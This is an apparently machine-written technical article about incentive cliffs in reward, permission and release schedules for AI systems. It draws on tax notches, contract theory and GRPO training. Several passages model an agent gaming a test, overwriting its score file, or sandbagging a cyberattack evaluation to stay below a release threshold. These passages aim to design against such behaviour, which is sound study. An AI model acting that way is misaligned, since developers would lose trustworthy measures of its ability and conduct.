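# Designing reward and permission schedules for AI systems without incentive cliffs

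## What an incentive cliff is and where AI systems meet one

An incentive cliff is a point on a schedule where a small change in behaviour produces a large jump in payoff. A schedule, such as a tax table, a sales bonus or a pass mark, is a rule that maps measured behaviour to a consequence. People who build AI systems write schedules too. A training process rewards an answer according to its score, an organisation lets a software agent act without approval once its record is good enough, and a developer uses test results to decide how widely to release a model.

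Economists have studied cliffs the longest, and they call them notches. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013), a review of notches in tax systems, describes an American tax credit for retirement savings. A married couple with an income of $30,000 received a credit of 50 per cent on up to $2,000 of deposits, while a couple with $30,001 received 20 per cent. One extra dollar of income could therefore cost a couple $600. Slemrod also counts bonuses for reaching a sales target as notches, and these are closer to the reward an AI developer gives a model for passing a test.

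### Four shapes

The measured score is *m*, and the payoff for that score is *S(m)*. Most schedules combine four shapes. The examples here use invented numbers and a threshold score of 80.

| Shape | Rule | Gain from 79 to 80 | Gain from 80 to 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0 below 80, then 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Ramp | 0 up to 60, then 5 a point until it reaches 100 at 80 | 5 | 0 |
| Straight line | 1.25 a point throughout | 1.25 | 1.25 |
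| Line with a kink | 1.25 a point up to 80, then 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

The review article *Bunching* (2016) defines a kink as a break in the slope of a schedule and a notch as a break in its level. The ramp therefore has two kinks and no notch. Governments have deliberately replaced notches with kinks. For example, an $8,000 American tax credit for first-time home buyers originally cut off at an income of $75,000 for a single person, but the 2010 extension phased it out gradually.

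A schedule's level and slope can also change abruptly at the same point. In one zone of Jerusalem in 2010, the annual property tax was 40.68 shekels per square metre for flats of up to 120 square metres and 54.70 for larger ones. The higher rate applied to the whole floor area, so the bill jumped by about 1,682 shekels at the limit and then rose faster with each extra square metre. Slemrod repeats an anecdote about buyers who bought two adjacent flats under the limit and knocked down the wall between them. This is a simple example of gaming, in which the measured score moves to the favourable side of the limit while the thing it should measure stays the same.

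Replacing a step with a slope does not remove the cliff if the slope is too short. Suppose that raising the score by one point takes effort worth 2 units of payoff. Crossing the ramp in the table, from 60 to 80, takes effort worth 40 and brings in 100. If the ramp is squeezed into the single point between 79 and 80, crossing it takes effort worth 2 and still brings in 100, the same as crossing the original step from 79. The squeezed ramp is mathematically continuous but is still a cliff in practice. If each point took effort worth 150 instead, even the original step would not be worth climbing from 79. Whether a system meets a cliff therefore depends on the size of the payoff change relative to the effort needed to move the score that far.

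Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues (2021), in *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces*, offer a measure that captures this. The usual test of smoothness takes the steepest slope between any two points, however close, and for a step the answer is infinite. Their version ignores pairs of points closer together than some distance α:

L_α = the largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)| / d(x, x′) over all pairs with d(x, x′) ≥ α.

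They devised it for the value of situations in a control problem, and applying it to payment rules extends that use, but the arithmetic is the same. Let α be the smallest change in score that an agent can bring about, say one point. The step and the squeezed ramp then both have a steepness of 100, and the twenty-point ramp has a steepness of 5.

### Where AI systems meet them

The clearest example of a reward schedule with a cliff comes from training models to write code. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual ways to reward a program based on its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of what the program does. The binary reward is 1 if the program passes every test for a problem and 0 otherwise. The pass-rate reward is the share of tests passed. If a program passes nine of ten tests, its binary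 reward is 0 and its pass-rate reward is 0.9. The pass-rate reward also rises in steps, but with ten tests each step is only 0.1.

Many real schedules mix the shapes. In *SecureCodeRL* (2026), a program earns 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error and 0.6 for printing any output at all. The reward then rises linearly as 0.6 + 0.4 × *k*/*T*, where *k* is the number of tests passed out of *T*. The early rewards are sensible because a model that cannot yet produce a running program needs some signal to learn from. But with ten tests, each pass adds only 0.04, while printing something adds 0.2, as much as five passes, even though a line of meaningless output takes almost no effort to write.

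Permission schedules reward an AI system with more freedom to act. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose one in which an agent moves from drafting work that a person must approve to carrying it out alone. The main measure is the share of recent outputs that a person had to correct. To qualify for promotion, an agent's share must not exceed a ceiling and must be lower than it was three periods earlier. A named human must then authorise the promotion. Suppose the period covers 50 outputs and the ceiling is 4 per cent. If its share has fallen as required, an agent with two corrections is eligible and an agent with three is not. Human authorisation makes the jump in autonomy less automatic but no smaller. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes a schedule already used in industry, for agents that repair a large cloud provider's network,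 with five levels of autonomy and thresholds between them.

A release schedule usually works the other way, with tighter restrictions at higher scores, because a high score indicates danger. Imagine a developer that sells a model to the public if it scores below 50 on a test of skill at cyberattacks, and only to vetted customers if it scores 50 or more. Moving from 49 to 50 would cost the developer the whole difference in revenue between the two kinds of release. The developer faces this cliff whatever the model is like. The model faces it too if it pursues some aim that wide release would serve, and it could then stay below 50 by deliberately underperforming on the test, which is known as sandbagging.

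### Agents, policies and principals

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves through rewards for what it does. The *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, and its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses them, whether that rule came from planning or from training. The *return* is the total reward that follows from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

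G = r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a future reward is worth than an immediate one. Reinforcement learning texts usually write it as γ, and game theory texts often use δ. With β = 0.9, a reward of 100 ten steps from now is worth about 35 today.

Discounting changes the height of a cliff. With a discount factor of β, a permission that brings in 1 unit at every future step is worth 1/(1 − β) at the moment of promotion, which is 10 if β is 0.9 and 100 if β is 0.99. The same threshold is therefore ten times as high for the more patient agent. Discounting also creates small jumps that the designer didn't put there. If one step reaches a goal worth *r*, then a position slightly further away, which needs two steps, is worth at most β*r*. Gottesman and colleagues argue that such jumps are the norm in tasks that reward reaching a goal. At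 β = 0.99 they amount to one per cent of the reward, which few people would call a cliff.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) treats a language model as the policy, the text so far as the situation, and the next token (a word or fragment of one) as an action. The reward may come from a mechanical check such as unit tests. Where no such check exists, developers train a second model, called a *reward model*, on human judgements and use its scores for the answers as the reward. These scores are a noisy approximation of what people prefer, so the reward model's errors become part of the reward schedule.

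*Policy gradient* methods train a model by making sampled actions more likely when they earned more reward than expected, and less likely when they earned less. In GRPO, the version Li and colleagues use, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, 16 in their experiments. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With the binary reward, if one program of the 16 passes, the average is 0.0625, the successful program's advantage is about 3.9, and each failure's is about −0.26. The update pushes the model strongly towards the successful program and weakly away from each failure. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model.

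Contract theory, the part of economics that studies how one party can motivate another, describes similar situations in different terms. A *principal* wants something done and announces a payment rule, and an *agent* then chooses how much effort to make. Effort is a burden to the agent, and the principal cannot observe it directly. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) applies this setup to people paid to check an AI system's work, so the agent is the human. Effort changes the result only when the AI has made a mistake, so the expected gain from checking is proportional to *p*, the probability of a mistake. To keep people checking at all, payment for accuracy has to grow roughly as 1/*p*, and the paper proves that no nonlinear schedule avoids this as long as pay depends on accuracy alone. This is the opposite problem to a cliff, because effort hardly changes the score.

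Contract theory and reinforcement learning share enough terms that it is easy to translate carelessly between them. Contract theory assumes a worker who has costs and preferences before any contract is offered, whereas reward in training adjusts the model's parameters, and whether the model comes to pursue reward is a separate question. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a long dictionary between game theory and reinforcement learning, grades each correspondence as an identity, a reduction backed by a theorem, or a structural analogy that fails under conditions one can state. On that scale, the comparison between taxpayers at a notch and language models in training is an analogy. It suggests what to look for in a training run, but someone still has to check the run itself.

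### Three kinds of jump

An incentive cliff is a jump in payoff as an agent's behaviour changes. The schedule stays fixed while the agent's score moves along it. Two other phenomena have similar names.

One kind of incentive cliff is a jump in learned behaviour as the reward function changes. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives a very simple example. An agent on a line earns *cx*, where *x* is its position and *c* is a number the designer picks. The best policy is to go right if *c* is slightly above zero and left if it is slightly below. The payoff is a straight line in both cases, yet the best policy flips. Xu calls such a flip a policy cliff and proves that it can occur wherever several actions tie for best. He states that discontinuous rewards are not the cause. Pass-or-fail rewards matter to his argument because they give the same payoff to many different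 answers and so produce many ties. A schedule with a step can therefore make learned behaviour fragile, but smoothing the step does not guarantee that the behaviour will be stable.

The other is a sudden gain in capability as models grow. Wei and colleagues (2022) called these gains emergent abilities, and *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that writers now use the term both for sudden jumps on benchmarks and for any skill that nobody trained for. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the choice of metric may create the jump, an argument that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent, the chance of a correct answer goes from 0.1 to 3 to 35 per cent. This marking rule resembles a reward given only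 when all tests pass, which is probably why people confuse sudden capability gains with incentive cliffs. But these gains come with model size and are not a response to an incentive. A sudden gain can take a new model past a release threshold that no person or model was trying to reach or avoid.

### Knowing the threshold and running into it

How a cliff affects an agent's behaviour depends on how the agent finds out about it. Garrido-Merchán separates planning, where the agent knows the rules of its situation and computes a solution, from learning, where it must approximate a solution from sampled experience. He thinks the most common source of confusion in the field is applying results about planning to learning.

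An auction shows the difference. In the simplified case that *Zero Collapse* (2026) uses, a losing bidder earns nothing and a winning bidder earns the value of the prize minus the bid. Suppose the prize is worth 10 and the rival bids 6. A bid of 5.99 earns 0, a bid of 6.01 earns 3.99, and higher bids earn steadily less. An agent that knows the rival's bid can calculate whether the prize is worth the cost of winning, and in this case it keeps bidding just over 6.

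A policy-gradient learner has no such number to work with. It tries a spread of bids, finds that the lower winning bids did better than the higher ones, and shifts the whole spread downwards. The winning samples don't show where the edge is. One update too many puts most of its bids below 6, where every bid earns zero, so those samples don't show which way to move to recover. The learner is most at risk of this when it bids right at the edge, which is where the planner does best.

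A language model can be in both situations at different times. During training, it encounters the threshold through samples, and the updates favour whatever was rewarded, whether or not the model represents the threshold. Once deployed, the same model may read the rule for expanding its permissions in a policy document and reason about it as a planner would. Keeping the threshold secret therefore hinders planning much more than training, because training can still push the model towards the rewarded side using rewards alone if enough samples fall on both sides.

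## How an agent that knows the threshold responds

An agent that knows the threshold can weigh the effort of reaching it against the payoff. It can raise its score by doing better work or by gaming the measure, and gaming may be easier.

### When gaming pays

Suppose an agent earns a bonus of 80 for scoring at least 80 on a test, and its best honest score is 78. It can add points by gaming the test, but each added point reduces its net reward by 1.5. That reduction might reflect computing time, or the chance that somebody notices and imposes a penalty. Gaming two points subtracts 3 and earns the bonus of 80, so the agent ends up 77 better off. An agent *d* points short of the threshold gains from gaming whenever 1.5*d* is less than 80, which includes any agent within 53.3 points, down to an honest score of about 27.

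A ramp makes each gamed point worth less. If the bonus *B* builds up evenly over *w* points, each point pays *B*/*w*. Gaming at a cost of *c* per point then loses money only if

B/w < c, which is the same as w > B/c.

In the example, *B*/*c* is 53.3. A 40-point ramp, from 40 to 80, rises by 2 per point and is too steep. A 60-point ramp, from 20 to 80, rises by 1.33 per point and passes. The table shows an agent's net gain from gaming its way up to 80.

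| Schedule | Honest score 78 | Honest score 60 | Honest score 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step at 80 | +77 | +50 | +20 |
| 40-point ramp | +1 | +10 | +20 |
| 60-point ramp | −0.33 | −3.33 | −6.67 |

The 40-point ramp removes nearly all the gain from gaming the last two points. But an agent that starts at 40 can still gain the whole bonus, as it could under the step.

The slope must also make honest work worthwhile. If earning a point honestly takes effort worth *h*, the slope has to lie between *h* and *c*. With *h* at 1, the 60-point ramp works, because the agent gains 0.33 on each honest point and would lose 0.17 on each gamed one. With *h* at 1.4, the same ramp discourages honest work as well as gaming, and only a width between 53.3 and 57.1 points works. With *h* at 2, no fixed slope works, because any slope that makes honest work worthwhile makes gaming even more worthwhile. The designer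 then has to raise *c*, lower *h*, or test the agent repeatedly so that a skill it learned honestly is rewarded more than once.

In practice, points are rarely all equally hard to game. Suppose the first gamed point takes effort equivalent to 0.5 units of reward, the second 1.0, the third 1.5, with each further point taking another 0.5 more. Under the step, an agent will game up to 17 points, for a total effort of 76.5. On the 60-point ramp it stops after two, because the third would take 1.5 units of effort and add only 1.33 of reward. However, it will game those two points from almost anywhere on the ramp, whereas under the step an agent with an honest score below 63 would not game at all. The ramp therefore replaces heavy gaming by some agents with light gaming by nearly all of them. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the score is for. Two false points on every record may matter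 little for ranking agents, but someone deciding which agents to trust may care a great deal about 17 false points on a few records.

Smoothing has a more serious limit when an agent loses the same amount however much it misreports. Suppose an agent can overwrite the file that records its score, and doing so reduces its payoff by 30 whatever number it writes. Under the step, every agent below 80 makes a net gain of 50 by overwriting the file. On the 60-point ramp, an agent at 78 would lose 30 to gain 2.67, so it has no reason to do it. An agent at 20 would still gain 80 and lose 30, and overwriting remains profitable for any honest score below 57.5. The ramp removes the outsized return to a small misreport, but an agent can still collect the full bonus with a large one, and only better protection of the file addresses that.

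### Stopping, giving up, waiting and gambling

Thresholds also distort the behaviour of agents that never falsify anything. An agent that could honestly score 95 has no reason to go past 80, because neither the step nor the ramp rewards a higher score. If each honest point takes effort worth 2 units of reward, an agent more than 40 points short of the step does nothing, because the effort needed to reach it would outweigh the bonus. The step motivates only the agents in between. On a ramp, the distance to the top doesn't matter in this way, because whether a point is worth earning depends only on the reward for that point and the effort it takes.

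Most targets apply to a period, which gives the agent a reason to move work between periods. The Baseline Scenario's *The Cost of Comp Plans* (2014) describes a commission plan at a software company under which a salesperson earned more by closing four deals in one quarter than one in each of four quarters. Suppose one, two, three and four deals in a quarter earn commissions of 1, 3, 6 and 10 units respectively. Four deals then earn 10 units if they close in the same quarter, but 4 if they close one per quarter. The company gets the same four deals either way, though the salesperson may have offered discounts to persuade customers to sign early.

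An agent can also gamble. Suppose its current work would score 78, and it can switch to a riskier option that is equally likely to score 76 or 80. Its average score is still 78, but its expected bonus under the step rises from 0 to 40. The binary reward for code creates the same incentive. An agent whose program fails a single test loses no reward by trying a rewrite that may fix the failure or break the whole program.

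In *Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent*, Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2020) study an agent that makes an effort, sees how the work is turning out, and can then add, without penalty, any noise that leaves the average unchanged. If the bonus jumps from 0 to 80 at a score of 80, and scores can fall as low as 0, the agent's best gamble from an honest score *m* below 80 is to end at 80 with probability *m*/80 and at 0 otherwise. Its expected bonus is then 80 × *m*/80, which equals *m*. At 78, the agent has a 97.5 per cent chance of the bonus and a 2.5 per cent chance of a disastrous score of 0.

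The agent has in effect turned the step into a straight line that pays 1 per point up to 80. The designer hoped the step would concentrate effort near the threshold, but gets the incentives of a straight line plus a lot of unnecessary risk. On any schedule, wherever a straight line between two points runs above the schedule, the agent can gamble between those points and collect the higher amount on average. Barron and colleagues prove that the designer would do at least as well by offering a schedule that leaves nothing to gain from gambling. They also show that shifting sales between periods is mathematically the same problem, except that the agent varies its output over time instead of by chance.

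### The case for a straight line

Economists have looked for general reasons to prefer linear pay, partly because firms use it so often even though textbook models usually recommend something more complicated. Their arguments rest on different assumptions, so each argument applies to an AI agent only if its assumptions hold for that agent.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, consider an agent who works over many periods and whose attitude to risk does not change with wealth. The best pay is a linear function of how often each kind of observable event occurs, with a rate for each kind. They attribute this partly to the agent having many strategies, which it can use to exploit a complicated nonlinear rule. A salesperson with a quota can coast after reaching it early or stop trying after a bad start. A fixed commission removes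 both incentives because the next sale always pays the same, whatever the salesperson has sold so far. Edmans and Gabaix later obtained contracts of the same tractable kind without the original assumptions about risk preferences, normally distributed noise and continuous time. In their discrete-time version, the agent acts after seeing the noise in each period.

A separate argument starts from the fact that designers often fail to foresee how an agent can respond. Slemrod recounts that favourable tax treatment of motorcycles in Indonesia led to a three-wheeled motorcycle with long benches for up to eight passengers. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) models a principal who knows some of the agent's possible actions but not what others exist, and who judges each contract by the worst result it could produce. Both sides care about how much money they get on average, the agent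 also cares about the effort its actions take, and the agent's pay can never fall below zero.

Suppose she pays the agent a third of output and knows of an action that would leave it with 400 after costs. If it chooses some unknown action instead, that action must leave it with at least 400 too. Its pay is therefore at least 400 on average, and she keeps twice its pay, so she gets at least 800. For a share α and a known net payoff to the agent of *V*, her guarantee is

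(1 − α)/α × V.

Carroll proves that some linear contract gives the principal the best guarantee of any contract. He starts from an arbitrary schedule and considers every combination of average output and average pay that some gamble could produce. Among those the agent would accept over its known actions, he picks the one worst for the principal. That point lies on the edge of the possible region. A straight line along that edge is itself a contract, and it guarantees the principal at least as much as the original schedule.

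The guarantee can be expensive for the principal. If a known action produces 100 at a cost of 25, paying half of output leaves the agent with 25 and guarantees the principal 25, the most that any share can guarantee. If she were sure that the agent's only alternative was to do nothing, she could offer a quarter of output, just enough to cover the cost, and keep 75. Linear pay is also best only among contracts that she fixes in advance. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) shows that choosing at random between linear contracts strictly improves the guarantee whenever the best linear contract gives the agent a positive share of output, provided she believes that randomising protects her against the worst case.

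Carroll's argument is hard to apply to AI systems mainly because it assumes that the principal receives the output she pays for. The agent can gamble with that output but cannot fake it. If a developer rewards an agent with a third of its test score and the agent inflates the score, the size of the reward no longer implies anything about the real value of the other two thirds. Linear rewards discourage gambling and moving work between periods, but they discourage inflating the score only if the agent gains less from each false point than it loses by faking it.

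The result for free gambling assumes a less pessimistic principal, who knows the possibilities and maximises her expected payoff. If the agent is indifferent to risk and its pay has a floor, a linear contract maximises profit. If the agent dislikes risk, the best schedule may flatten at high output. Barron and colleagues also examine gambling that costs more as it adds more variance. The best schedule then curves upwards a little, though not enough to make gambling worthwhile, and it approaches a straight line as gambling becomes free. This resembles the trade-off between a ramp's slope and the cost of gaming it.

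A principal often cannot see the internal arrangements of the organisation she deals with, and a user is in a similar position when an AI agent hands tasks to other agents. Walton and Carroll (2022), in *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, ask when linear contracts remain best in such cases and identify two conditions on how the other side may respond. Under *Richness*, if the other side might produce some pattern of output, it might also produce any other pattern with the same average output and higher average pay. Under *Responsiveness*, if a new contract raises the expected pay for everything the other side might have chosen under the old one and lowers it for an option the other side would not have chosen, the other side still won't choose that option.

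Together, the conditions are enough to make linear contracts optimal. They hold when a supervisor between the principal and the worker knows everything the worker can do. They can fail when the supervisor knows no more than the principal and plans for the worst case. Raising the supervisor's pay then may not change the worker's behaviour in the expected direction, and a nonlinear contract can do better.

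Some models lead to a schedule that is flat at first and then rises. In *Robust Contracting with Additive Noise* (Carroll and Meng, 2016), luck adds to or subtracts from output, and the agent sees its luck before deciding how hard to work. A linear contract produces the same effort whatever the luck. But the principal can get the same effort more cheaply by paying nothing for very low output, which an agent making that effort would never produce.

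*Simple Incentives and Diverse Beliefs* (Rosenthal, 2025) derives a contract with a similar shape from a different kind of uncertainty. The principal and the agent agree on the average output from each level of effort, but the principal does not know what the agent believes about the spread around that average. The best contract then pays max(αy + β, 0) for output *y*. In one example, output can range from 0 to 160. Low, medium and high effort cost the agent 0, 5 and 20 and produce 40, 80 and 120 on average. The principal wants to maximize output minus wages.

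If she pays a fixed share, she has to offer three-eighths of output to be sure of high effort, which leaves her 75. If she instead pays nothing on output up to 80 and hands over everything above it, the agent will choose medium or high effort whatever it believes about the spread, and by her own estimate she keeps 80 either way. This advantage disappears if output can range up to 250, because an agent making little effort could then hope for more from a lucky result. Three-eighths of output is then the best offer again. Rosenthal calls his schedule a linear bonus contract, but unlike an ordinary bonus, it has a kink where pay begins instead of a jump.

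### Reading a pile-up at a threshold

If agents respond to a threshold, an excess of them should end up just on its favourable side. Economists measure this excess with a *bunching estimate*. They count the cases at each score, leave out the scores near the threshold, and fit a smooth curve to the rest to estimate what the counts would have been without the threshold.

Suppose a large set of test runs has a bonus threshold at a score of 80. A curve fitted to the scores farther from 80 predicts 50 runs at each score near it.

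| Score | 77 | 78 | 79 | 80 | 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted runs | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Actual runs | 50 | 31 | 12 | 107 | 50 |

There are 57 more runs than predicted at 80, and 57 fewer at 78 and 79 combined. The bunching estimate is 57/50, or 1.14 times the normal count. The missing runs suggest that most of the extra ones moved up by a point or two. We can't tell from the counts how they moved, because two more hours of honest work and two falsified answers would produce the same counts.

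Inferring how strongly agents respond to incentives in general is harder. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2022), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, show that in the standard model this can be inferred from a jump in a tax schedule, because the jump empties a range of incomes that people would otherwise have chosen. It can't be inferred from a kink without further assumptions, because a large cluster of people at a kink may mean either that they respond strongly or that many of them would have had incomes close to that level anyway.

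Estimates for self-employed married Americans who face kinks in a tax credit for low earners illustrate the problem. The usual method implies that income rises by 0.77 per cent when the share of extra income that people keep rises by 1 per cent. Under weaker assumptions, one method gives 0.55 per cent and another gives at least 0.48 per cent. A pile-up at a threshold is therefore good evidence that people respond to it, but weaker evidence about how they would respond to a different schedule.

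### What sales targets do to people

Ian Larkin's 2014 study analysed the software company's records of nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years. The average deal was worth about $350,000, at a discount of more than 30 per cent. The Baseline Scenario reports a striking effect on when deals closed, and also an effect on revenue. Barron and colleagues cite Larkin's study and Oyer (1998) as evidence that salespeople bring sales forward or hold them back to exploit accelerating pay. Company accounts are consistent with this, since manufacturing firms sell more at the end of their fiscal year and less at the beginning than in the middle, even after allowing for the calendar. Individual deals are better evidence on timing, because company totals cannot show whether staff worked harder in the last months, cut prices or merely moved orders.

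Kuhn and Yu (2021), in *Kinks as Goals*, studied a setting where those forms of gaming were difficult. A Chinese menswear company paid the sales teams of 103 shops by the month, and the data for 2016 cover 34,863 shop-days. Each shop's target was its own sales in the same month of the previous year. Reaching it earned each team member a bonus and spared them a small penalty, together worth $18.76, or 3.5 per cent of average monthly pay. The commission rate on further sales also rose to 1.5 times the basic rate. It rose again to 1.8 times the basic rate at 130 per cent of the target and to 2 times at 160 per cent, with no lump sum at either point. Payslips labelled the four ranges "Standard", "Good", "Excellent" and "Superb".

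Standard theory predicts bunching at the target, where pay jumps, and a gap around the higher thresholds, where pay starts to rise faster but doesn't jump. Teams that find the higher rate worth reaching should go well past the threshold, and the rest should stop well short of it.

To test this, Kuhn and Yu looked at the last day of the month in shops where a threshold was within three days' normal sales. They compared the spread of sales on those days with the spread on the same shop's other days, adjusting for weekdays and holidays. The table gives the chance of landing in the $100 band that contains the threshold, and the difference in average daily sales.

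| Threshold | Usual chance of landing in the band | Increase on the last day when in reach | Difference in the day's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 10.3% | 9.2 points | 41% higher |
| 130% of target | 7.7% | 11.4 points | 33% higher |
| 160% of target | 5.9% | 14.9 points | Not statistically significant |

The teams bunched at all three thresholds. Since the two higher ones carried no lump sum, money alone does not explain the result. Kuhn and Yu suggest that teams valued reaching "Excellent" or "Superb" for its own sake, or that falling short of a threshold felt like a loss. Charities often publish donors' names under titles such as "founder" according to the size of the gift, and Slemrod cites evidence that these gifts also cluster at the bottom of each bracket. In the shops, larger and more experienced teams bunched more, which is easier to explain if they used the thresholds as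 shared goals than if they misunderstood the pay rule.

Bunching was strongest when the threshold was between one and two days' sales away, and weaker when it was nearer or further. But a threshold can only motivate a team that has a chance of reaching it, and at most month-ends no threshold was close. The target was within reach on 11.5 per cent of last days, the 130 per cent threshold on 7.3 per cent, and the 160 per cent threshold on 3.3 per cent.

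These results complicate the case against nonlinear pay. Sales rose when a threshold came within reach, and the staff had few ways to cheat. They had almost no say over prices, the till recorded every sale at once, customers could not return their purchases, and few customers had a lasting relationship with the shop that would let staff delay an order. In terms of the gaming condition, faking a sale was harder than making a real one. The software salespeople had much more control over timing and price.

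The shop study compares days within one pay scheme, so it does not show that the company would have sold less under a straight commission with the same total pay. Kuhn and Yu are more confident about the bunching than about the sales increases, because a run of good trading could both raise the day's sales and bring a threshold within reach. Schoettner finds that bonuses do better than commissions when the firm can observe sales partway through the period.

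### Looking for the same responses in language models

A language-model agent doesn't need income and may not care how its performance is labelled. But it has learned from much human writing about quotas and bonuses, so it could reproduce human habits without sharing the motives behind them. Evidence from salespeople can therefore help designers choose which responses to test for, but it can't show how strong those responses will be in a model.

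Such a test has an advantage over research on taxpayers, because a developer can run the same agent on the same tasks with the threshold moved. One group of runs might have a bonus at 80, another a bonus at 70, and a third no bonus. The runs without a bonus show the score distribution that a bunching estimate can only approximate with a smooth curve. If the pile-up moves from 80 to 70 along with the bonus, the agent is responding to the threshold. If it stays at 80, the more likely cause is the set of tasks, which may include a group that this agent cannot do.

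Checking the same work against hidden tests helps to separate effort from gaming. If the runs that reached 80 do no better on the hidden tests than the runs that stopped at 78, the last two points were probably false. The developer can then vary the penalty for gaming, for example by deducting units from the payoff for each extra attempt at the visible tests. On the 60-point ramp, an agent that weighs only penalties and payoffs should stop gaming once the penalty per false point exceeds 1.33 units. If it does not game even when the penalty is only 0.1 units, something other than the schedule is restraining it, such as its training or its instructions. The instructions for the runs without a bonus should still mention the number 80, because a model may drift towards a number in its prompt even without a bonus for reaching it.

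## How a learning algorithm responds to a threshold

A policy-gradient learner learns about a threshold only from its own attempts, so the same threshold can give it a clear direction or none, depending on how much those attempts vary.

### How random attempts smooth a step

Suppose a learner draws each attempt from a normal distribution with mean *m* and spread (standard deviation) *s*. An attempt above the threshold *h* earns 1 and any other earns 0. The reward for a single attempt jumps at *h*, but the average reward is the probability of landing above *h*, which changes smoothly as the mean moves:

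J(m) = Φ((m − h)/s)

Here Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given value. The slope of the average reward is

dJ/dm = φ((m − h)/s) / s,

where φ is the height of the bell curve at that value.

The learner doesn't need to know either formula. Each successful attempt *a* pulls the mean towards itself with a strength of (a − m)/s², while failures earn 0 and exert no pull. On average, the pull equals dJ/dm, so the learner can climb a smooth curve even though the reward is flat on both sides of the jump. The table shows the results for a spread of 0.5.

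| Position of the mean | Chance of success | Slope of average reward | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the threshold | 50% | 0.80 | 2 |
| 1 unit below | 2.3% | 0.11 | 44 |
| 2 units below | 0.003% | 0.0003 | About 31,600 |

Two units below the threshold, the slope is still nonzero, but a learner that makes 50 attempts per update would go through about 630 updates with nothing to learn from before its first success.

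A learner with a wider spread can detect the threshold from further away. With a spread of 2, the slope two units below the threshold is 0.12, about 450 times as steep as with a spread of 0.5. At any distance from the threshold, the slope is steepest when the spread equals that distance. But a wide spread causes more failures once the learner's mean is above the threshold. With its mean two units above, a learner with a spread of 2 still fails 16 per cent of the time, while one with a spread of 0.5 almost never fails. Exploring widely at first and narrowly later helps, but a learner that narrows its attempts while still below the threshold may never find it.

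Noise in the environment also smooths a jump, but only over a distance similar to the size of the noise. Gottesman and colleagues showed this for the small jumps that discounting creates where a goal becomes one step further away. They simulated a swimmer moving against a current and added random movement with a standard deviation of 3 per cent of the strongest stroke. The jumps disappeared, but the steepest slopes remained much steeper than the overall trend.

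### When every attempt earns the same reward

A language model explores by sampling different answers to the same problem. In GRPO, the training method that compares answers within a group, a group affects the model only if its rewards differ. Let *p* be the chance that one answer succeeds and *G* the number of answers in the group. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance of a group with both successes and failures as

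1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ.

With groups of eight answers per problem and a success rate of 50 per cent, more than 99 per cent of groups contain both successes and failures. At a success rate of 1 per cent, about 92 per cent of groups contain no success, and the model learns nothing from them. Increasing the group size to 64 would still leave 53 per cent of groups without a success.

The model also learns nothing from a group with no failures, and at a success rate of 99 per cent, about 92 per cent of groups have none. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training problems, describes how useful problems run out as the model masters the easy ones and keeps failing the hard ones. The average reward then levels off, and a developer can easily mistake this for a sign that the model has learned all it can. Counting the groups with identical rewards would let the developer tell the two cases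 apart.

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that such groups made up 85 per cent of the total at the worst point of training, which left the model effectively frozen. The paper also defines a success rate below which most groups carry no signal. For groups of eight, this rate is about 8 per cent by the formula above. Increasing the reward for a success, say from 1 to 2, does not change how many groups carry no signal.

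It is harder to say how much this loss of signal harms the final model. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO at many points in training and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct answer and relative performance. But a weaker model fails more problems whatever the cause of its weakness, so the correlation cannot show that the missing signal held it back.

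*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) tests a simple remedy that drops the comparison with the group average. Every correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and every incorrect one gets −1, so a group of eight failures still changes the model. The paper reports that learning depended on whether groups with identical results produced a signal, not on the average size of the updates. However, eight failures show the model only what to avoid. Making them less likely makes other answers more likely, and on a problem with a 1 per cent success rate, most of those will be wrong too. Partial credit could guide the model better by showing which failures came closest.

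### Full-sized updates from trivial differences

GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies the differences when rewards vary only slightly. If one program out of eight passes its tests and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, the successful program's advantage is 2.65 and each failure's is −0.38.

Now suppose all eight programs are equally good, but one earns 0.901 and the others earn 0.900. The differences from the average and the standard deviation are both a thousand times smaller, so the advantages are again 2.65 and −0.38. The formula in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero, but this affects the result only if the constant is not much smaller than the standard deviation. The model receives as strong a push towards a program that scores 0.001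 higher as towards the only program that works. This matters most when the reward comes from a reward model, which may give slightly different scores to equally good answers.

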